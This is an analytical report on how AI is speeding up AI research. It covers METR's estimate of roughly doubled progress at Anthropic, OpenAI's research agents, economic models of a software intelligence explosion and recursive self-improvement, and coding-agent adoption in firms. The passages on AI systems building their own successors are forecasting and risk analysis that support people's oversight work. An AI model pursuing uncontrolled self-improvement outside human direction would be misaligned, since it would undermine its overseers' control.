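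METR had not expected a large acceleration. Returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so the other inputs would have to increase a great deal to double the pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

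The result is more striking because almost all of METR's baseline period came after the previous acceleration. The baseline begins in March 2024, and Epoch AI dates that acceleration, when growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled, to April 2024. However, Epoch AI's date is based on the best models from all developers, and Anthropic's own progress may not have followed the same pattern.

### How firm is the factor of two?

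The estimate of 1.9 depends a good deal on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the gap may arise because the earlier figures for Anthropic understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

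METR also suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow for other reasons. For example, if the company's normal earlier pace was 20% higher than the measured one, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The index could also rise faster than the models' general usefulness, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, whereas much research is harder to grade. But METR says it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, continuing automation could speed up progress again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

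The scores of several newer internal models in METR's data make it much less likely that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that these scores rule out a single jump, but the new trend still covers only about a year. He accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump. Anthropic's trend line up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months of progress at that rate, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 was back near the line. A single model so far above the trend could result from luck or an unusually large training run.

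### Compute kept growing

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but compute may still have been important. If a company increases training compute fivefold in each of two years, the increase contributes about the same amount to progress in both. It can't explain why the second year brought more progress than the first, but both years would have brought less progress without it.

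Let c be the share of earlier progress that came from growing training compute, and s the speed-up in total progress. If the contributions add up and compute's contribution per year stays the same, everything else must have sped up by a factor of

(s − c)/(1 − c)

| Compute's share of earlier progress | Total speed-up of 1.3 | Total speed-up of 1.9 | Total speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
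| 40% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to algorithms and the rest to training compute and spending on data, which would put compute's share at no more than 40%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that compute's share is slightly under half. If total progress became 1.9 times as fast, progress from algorithms, data and everything else except training compute probably became two to three times as fast, because the extra research labour did not change how fast training compute grew.

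METR's confident statement also covers only training compute. The compute used for experiments and for running research agents could have grown faster than before. Anthropic had more money for chips, with revenue growing about tenfold a year according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Agents need chips to run, so some of the progress that METR credits to AI may also depend on a larger supply of compute.

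METR's very uncertain guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would multiply that pace by 1.6. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

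The public evidence for the 80% is weaker than that for the acceleration itself. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute, and Anthropic's staff said AI was helping them a great deal. But staff reports are a weak measure of a company's overall progress, and an unrelated improvement in training methods could have happened at the same time.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Even if the finding is right, some input still limits the pace of progress. For example, Anthropic could continue to progress quickly and still be able to progress faster with twice the chips.

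### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

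Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model's capabilities and risks, also found no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz gives its estimate as at least 1.5, and the later system card for Haiku 5.5 reported 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

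| Document | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the August report | Just under 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |

These figures differ less than they seem. METR's interval includes both system-card estimates, and a few strong new models can easily change a slope that covers only a year. Some of the disagreement may also come from measuring different things. The public August statement was about how much AI sped up research, whereas METR's 1.9 includes every cause. If METR's 80% is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is still less than a doubling.

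The exact figure matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

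Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Brinsa complains that readers got METR's conclusion without the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

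Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

### From faster coding to faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote much of it, while engineers directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

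Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large effect. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone appear to have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that only Claude checked his mathematics.

The gain in a researcher's output from writing more code depends heavily on the code's quality. Suppose coding has half the weight in that output, with an elasticity of substitution of one between coding and other work. Eight times as much equally useful code would then multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. If all that code is in total only three times as useful as the original code, output rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

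Staff reported much larger gains in informal Slack polls. On average, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

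Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, research may not be 12 times as fast. If the gain applied to half of a researcher's work and the other half took as long as before, the work would take 0.5 + 0.5/12 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85 times. Overall progress can also speed up less than researchers' work does. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

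If the same relationship held at higher speeds, engineering would have to become three to five times as fast for AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.6. That engineering speedup is well below what Anthropic's staff reported and not obviously too high given the growth in merged code. The rough agreement makes METR's estimate more believable, though AI may also have helped with parts of research other than engineering.

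In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of automation. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is not independent evidence. METR's interviews suggest that AI assistance was still contributing more to progress than fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

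### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI has measured its agents mainly by the tasks they can finish. In September 2026 it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In its accounts from September and November, the agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

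Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is useless. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher spends an average of

0.5 + (1 − p) × 3 hours

At a success rate of 23%, this comes to 2.8 hours, so delegation would save the researcher 6% of the time. At 46%, it comes to 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. Doubling the success rate can therefore much more than double the benefit, because the researcher has to check every attempt, even those that fail.

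Success also varied by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring runs and 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model. With the same invented times, delegation would save 62% of a researcher's time on monitoring and 8% on inference code. A company can automate monitoring almost immediately and still need about as many engineers for inference code.

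OpenAI also reported that its internal ECI scores were rising by 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's trend for the best public models. The difference is a small one of 2.4 points a year, or about two months of progress at the public rate. These figures don't show how OpenAI's current pace compares with its earlier pace, so they can't confirm or contradict the doubling at Anthropic.

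People still choose the direction of the work. OpenAI said in September that its staff set the research priorities, although the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Tests outside the companies

Open-ended research appears to be much harder for agents than well-defined tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

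There are only two case studies, and they used models weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October, so they don't show what the best agents can do now. But they fit what the companies report. Agents could write the code and run the experiments before they could reliably produce a result that an expert would accept.

Independent researchers can usually test only released models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are improving fast on METR's tests of research-related skills and that this improvement is becoming harder to measure.

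### Which steps from idea to use became faster

The clearest gains are in testing ideas. Researchers at both companies use agents to write code, and OpenAI's agents can often monitor runs without help. This lets a team try more ideas if it has enough chips, and OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher suggests its teams are doing so. There is less evidence that agents have made researchers better at choosing which ideas to test.

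The results for scaling up are mixed. OpenAI's low success rate on inference code suggests that specialised engineering still takes a lot of human work, as it did for mixture of experts. McCandlish also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An agent might fix a failed job sooner, but the final training run still takes weeks or months on a given set of chips.

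Developers may be adopting new methods faster than before. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months, which gave it several chances to use new methods. But the public evidence doesn't show how often it trained comparable models in earlier years, so it isn't clear how much of this is new.

User adoption did not speed up in the same way. Anthropic was already using its strongest models for its own research, while its customers had to use older ones. Whether Anthropic's gains can compound depends on how much each new model improves the research that produces the next.

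## Forecasts of runaway growth: what they assume about ideas and compute

In a software intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating because AI systems did the research, even if the stock of chips stopped growing. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show that such an explosion has begun. Forecasters therefore use models to estimate what would happen without that growth. In most of these models, the outcome depends on two opposing effects. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research than the last.

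### When the loop accelerates

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research per month. In a simple version of the model,

growth rate of A = c × R / A^(1/r)

Here c is a constant and r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Dividing by A^(1/r) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If r is one, for example, a team of constant size makes half as much proportional progress each month after efficiency doubles.

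As long as people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then equals k × A, where k is another constant, and

growth rate of A = c × k × A^(1 − 1/r)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if r is above one, because the exponent is then positive, and slows if r is below one, because the exponent is negative. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times as long when r is 1.2 and 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8.

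Eth and Davidson (2025) guess in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that efficiency might double every month or two just after full automation, compared with about every six months when they wrote. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | Days it takes, r = 1.2 | Total days | Days it takes, r = 0.8 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
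| 2nd | 27 | 57 | 36 | 66 |
| 3rd | 24 | 81 | 42 | 108 |
| 4th | 21 | 102 | 50 | 159 |
| 5th | 19 | 121 | 60 | 219 |
| 10th | 11 | 188 | 143 | 738 |

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 275 days. That can't happen, because r must fall towards zero as algorithms approach physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. With r at 0.8, the loop would fade, but efficiency would still rise almost 120-fold in the first year, compared with Ho's best guess of about 10-fold a year for recent progress.

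### Estimating r from past research

When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for language models and image recognition. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it from image recognition. Tadepalli compares these figures with a new estimate for the efficiency of running AI models, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support.

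| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with judgement | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |

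Much of the uncertainty comes from measurements of algorithmic progress, which disagree widely, but r also depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli uses a pooled estimate that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Staff at leading laboratories have grown at 0.86 a year on the same scale, which makes r 1.07 and implies a loop that barely accelerates. If experiment compute also counts, input growth rises to 1.15 and r falls to 0.8, which implies a loop that fades. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would put r above 4, which implies explosive growth.

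Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 also includes some generous adjustments. Most of their starting estimates were between 0.8 and 1.6. They argued that the true value could be up to twice as high because post-training improvements multiply the gains from better training algorithms. It could perhaps be twice as high again because measures of efficiency don't fully capture new capabilities. Then they roughly halved the range, because researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not have the ever-growing computing power for experiments that past researchers had.

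### The case for an explosion on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson begin with the number of automated AI researchers that could be run. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that the same chips could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach millions within a few years. The first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, which would make this workforce much smaller, but later efficiency gains would enlarge it again.

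But these AI researchers would share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates gave opposite answers on how much that would matter. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could partly get around the shortage by catching design errors before a run, stopping experiments as soon as the result is clear and working more on methods that need little training. They also point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This shows that developers can extrapolate the performance of a known method. It is weaker evidence that they can tell from small tests which new method will work best at scale, as the Chinchilla correction illustrates.

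Training time could also slow the loop, since a new frontier model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. This seems right if r is well above one, but the delay matters for forecasts of how much progress could happen in a single year. Davidson and Houlden put a 60% chance on an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one.

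### If training runs stop growing

Scale-dependent innovations are a more specific reason to distrust past estimates of r. Forethought's estimate of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at constant compute is, on a logarithmic scale, only about half the gain with growing training runs. If the same correction applied to r, an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and even the estimate of 1.89 for language models to just below one.

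*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates how compute could limit algorithmic progress with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If a developer's compute then stays fixed, capability stops at T², however good its algorithms become. But past progress may be a misleading guide, according to the paper, because developers may have found methods that work best at large scale as a result of scaling up. With fixed chips, they would look for different methods. Forethought also thinks scale dependence could count for or against runaway growth, depending on the rest of the model.

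Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replied on 26 November that the bias is probably small in the figures AI companies use. He illustrates this with invented numbers:

1. In 2025, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations. In 2026, it uses better methods and 3 × 10^25 operations.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.
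3. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would not have tripled. The company should therefore also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations.
4. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain at the old scale is 2.5.

The bias is small here because the company compares methods only a year apart. Both sets use Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over older networks cancels out. A study that compares today's methods with those of 2012 includes all of that advantage.

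Even so, a small bias matters when r is close to one. Because r depends on growth rates, we should compare the logarithms of the two gains. Without rounding, the gain at the new scale is 3.3, and ln 2.5 is 24% smaller than ln 3.3. The correction would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson chose the numbers only as an illustration, so they aren't evidence that this would happen or that the bias is harmless.

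A one-year comparison also doesn't show what would happen if compute stayed fixed for longer. Eth and Davidson warn that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips might run out of easy discoveries.

To settle the question, laboratories would have to publish results from the test in Davidson's third and fourth steps, preferably for several years and at several scales. That would give a better numerator for r. Calculating the denominator requires the growth rates of staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, and each one's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found almost no public data on the cost of running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months,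 but this is of little use for estimating r without the share itself.

### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research at any company, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much more productive each better model has to make research for the loop to sustain itself. The condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

where e is the proportional rise in research productivity for each extra ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points that developers gain when effective compute rises 2.7-fold. The paper sets r to one, because it takes both algorithmic efficiency and research input to have tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if e is above 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

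The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, and the staff's estimate was probably too high.

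METR's November findings suggest a gain below the 15% per point that the loop needs, a rate at which productivity doubles every five points. They imply that AI roughly doubled the pace of progress from everything except training compute. If that happened over a year in which scores rose 14 points, the gain was about 5% per point. Research input may have risen more than the pace of progress because some work was duplicated, but even a fourfold rise in input would be only about 10% per point.

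These averages could hide a recent increase. In Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5. If the two models were less than five ECI points apart, the reported gain would exceed the threshold, but the polls are very weak evidence.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests calculating e from spending. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 35% more AI researchers. The effect on research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. That share would have to be about half to reach the threshold at the upper estimate, and even the entire budget would fall just short at the lower one. Full automation alone might therefore not sustain the loop, but the estimates come from models released before 2024.

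Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to become five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. METR's findings suggest a factor of about three by the calculation above, and the economics paper's 9% suggests less than two. These numbers are imprecise, but all of them imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of real research tasks. In the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, and Naam calculates from GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores that its figure would be about four hours. He grants that the tasks are different, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence that autonomous research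 is harder than benchmarks suggest.

Naam's data are weaker evidence about the pace of progress. OpenAI's agents have improved since the data ended, and METR found a doubling at Anthropic even though agents still contributed mainly as assistants. METR's findings weaken any inference that agents that complete only short tasks unaided must bring a small speed-up. They do less to weaken Naam's conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

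### More capable or cheaper AI researchers

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace one exceptional researcher, and that the same may be true of copies of a weak model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

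Runaway growth requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with less compute for each.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each, comparable to r, and both must exceed one:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
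|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. In Tadepalli's fit, each doubling lets AI take over 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The fit relies on just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the 60% to 30% but still leaves the return on capability at about 1.4. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

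The 49% figure is the share of simulations that exploded when the inputs varied across the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Because the model leaves out experiment compute, its results apply only if the AI researchers can run the experiments they need.

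METR's November findings neither confirm nor contradict this result. They cover one company whose compute was growing, so they don't show how fast efficiency would improve on fixed chips. A doubling of the pace is also consistent with r above or below one. A burst of extra research speeds up progress in both cases, but later doublings get shorter if r is above one and longer if it is below.

An explosion could also stall if AI researchers can improve only part of the training process. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case in which training depends on two processes, and the total compute required is the sum of what each needs. If both need the same amount and AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. The resulting spurt of progress could look like the start of an explosion for a while.

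### Whether data will run short

In the 2026 experiments with public training recipes and text collections, newer data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI researchers could improve recipes but not data, r would fall to about a third of its measured value, and every central estimate in the earlier table would be well below one. An explosion therefore depends on whether AI systems can produce the data their successors need.

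Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the disagreement through the views of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, and Davidson. Reed argues that running a laboratory takes many unwritten skills that people learn from experience, such as judging research ideas and managing huge computing clusters. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

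Davidson expects AI researchers to find algorithms that learn from far less data. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that such learning is possible. He also thinks companies will pay for whatever data they need. By some guesses, they already use around 20% of their compute to generate data.

The data limit seems more plausible for some skills than for others. AI systems can generate large amounts of reliable training material for mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. Checking whether a company followed a good research strategy is much harder. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that this work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

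*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that progress might accelerate only in narrow capabilities. AI could become extremely good at mathematics, coding and making algorithms more efficient, while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to grade. The self-improvement loop could continue, because AI would still be getting better at optimising algorithms, but it would have a smaller effect on the rest of the economy.

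METR's tentative finding that Anthropic faces no significant data bottleneck is evidence against an immediate limit. It doesn't resolve Reed's objection, because Anthropic can still buy data from human experts at today's pace, and an explosion would need the supply to keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write in METR's note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that they don't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

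### How compute changes the dates

Some forecasters give dates for the automation of AI research, which would have to come before the kind of explosion that Eth and Davidson describe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of a system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a February forecast listed in METR's *Notes*, Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. He used a simplified version of a model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. According to Naam, forecasters on a related project, AI 2040, still expect a future roughly like the one in AI 2027.

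Any date that comes from extending a trend depends on an assumption about compute. *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) helps show how much that assumption matters. Tadepalli uses the study to attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the rest to training compute, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year. The table applies this split to the time needed to get from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, about a month of full-time work.

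| Assumption | Horizon doubles every | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year | 131 days | 1.2 years |
| Compute growth slows to 2.5-fold a year | 166 days | 1.5 years |
| The same, and algorithmic progress slows in proportion | 215 days | 2.0 years |
| Compute stops growing, but algorithmic progress continues | 286 days | 2.7 years |
| Compute growth slows to 2.5-fold, but AI doubles algorithmic progress | 105 days | 1.0 year |

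The slower rate of 2.5-fold is roughly the growth in total AI chip sales, which might limit laboratories once they can no longer increase their share of the market. If algorithms improve independently of compute, the slowdown delays the one-month horizon by only about four months. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, the delay more than doubles, and if compute stopped growing, the horizon would never reach one month. A doubling of algorithmic progress, like the one METR's findings suggest at Anthropic, would more than make up for the slowdown. These dates are rough because the study's interval for yearly algorithmic progress runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

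Faster growth in chips brings forecast dates forward but doesn't make a software-only explosion more likely. The mathematical reason, given in *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms*, is that the product of two exponentials is still an exponential. Chips could help cause a broader explosion only if their growth accelerated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this might happen, with better models earning more revenue that pays for more chips and data. Limited power supplies, political opposition to data centres and factory construction times would slow that loop.

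In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert saw a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) gave 8%. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have to become more than five times as fast to reach that rate. METR's findings suggest that it has become two to three times as fast at one company, which is less than the tripling would require but doesn't rule it out.

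## Coding agents in firms: adoption by users

Faster research in AI laboratories benefits the wider economy only when people outside them use the models. Coding agents, which read and edit code and run tests with limited supervision, offer the best evidence on how this happens, because programmers adopted them early and software companies record most of what their programmers do. Adoption has three steps: a firm gets the tool, its staff change how they work, and its output changes. So far, coding agents have brought large gains in writing code but much smaller gains in software that people use.

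### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029. Earlier figures are lower and not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. In October 2026, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

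Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that adoption around the end of 2025 was 18% of firms, but 32% when weighted by employment. Firms expected the unweighted rate to reach 22% within six months, and it rose almost exactly that much.

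Other surveys give much higher figures, largely because they sample different groups. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, though some of their employers probably didn't count this as use by the firm. A Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its small-business programme found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

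McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Most were from companies that already use AI, so the survey is more useful for measuring how deeply companies use AI than how many use it. About two in ten respondents, and 31% of those at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, said their organisations were scaling up coding agents. The share of these large companies scaling AI agents of any kind rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies stayed at 22%.

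### What changed at one software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

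The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because some of this increase may have had other causes than AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as developers gained experience with it.

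That estimate could be too low, because it leaves out any benefit that reached everyone at once. It could also be too high, because it may credit AI with some of the output of developers who used it heavily because they had more to do. Better models also arrived during the same months, so they may explain part of the gain attributed to experience. Two other statistical methods gave average adoption effects of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

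The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain.

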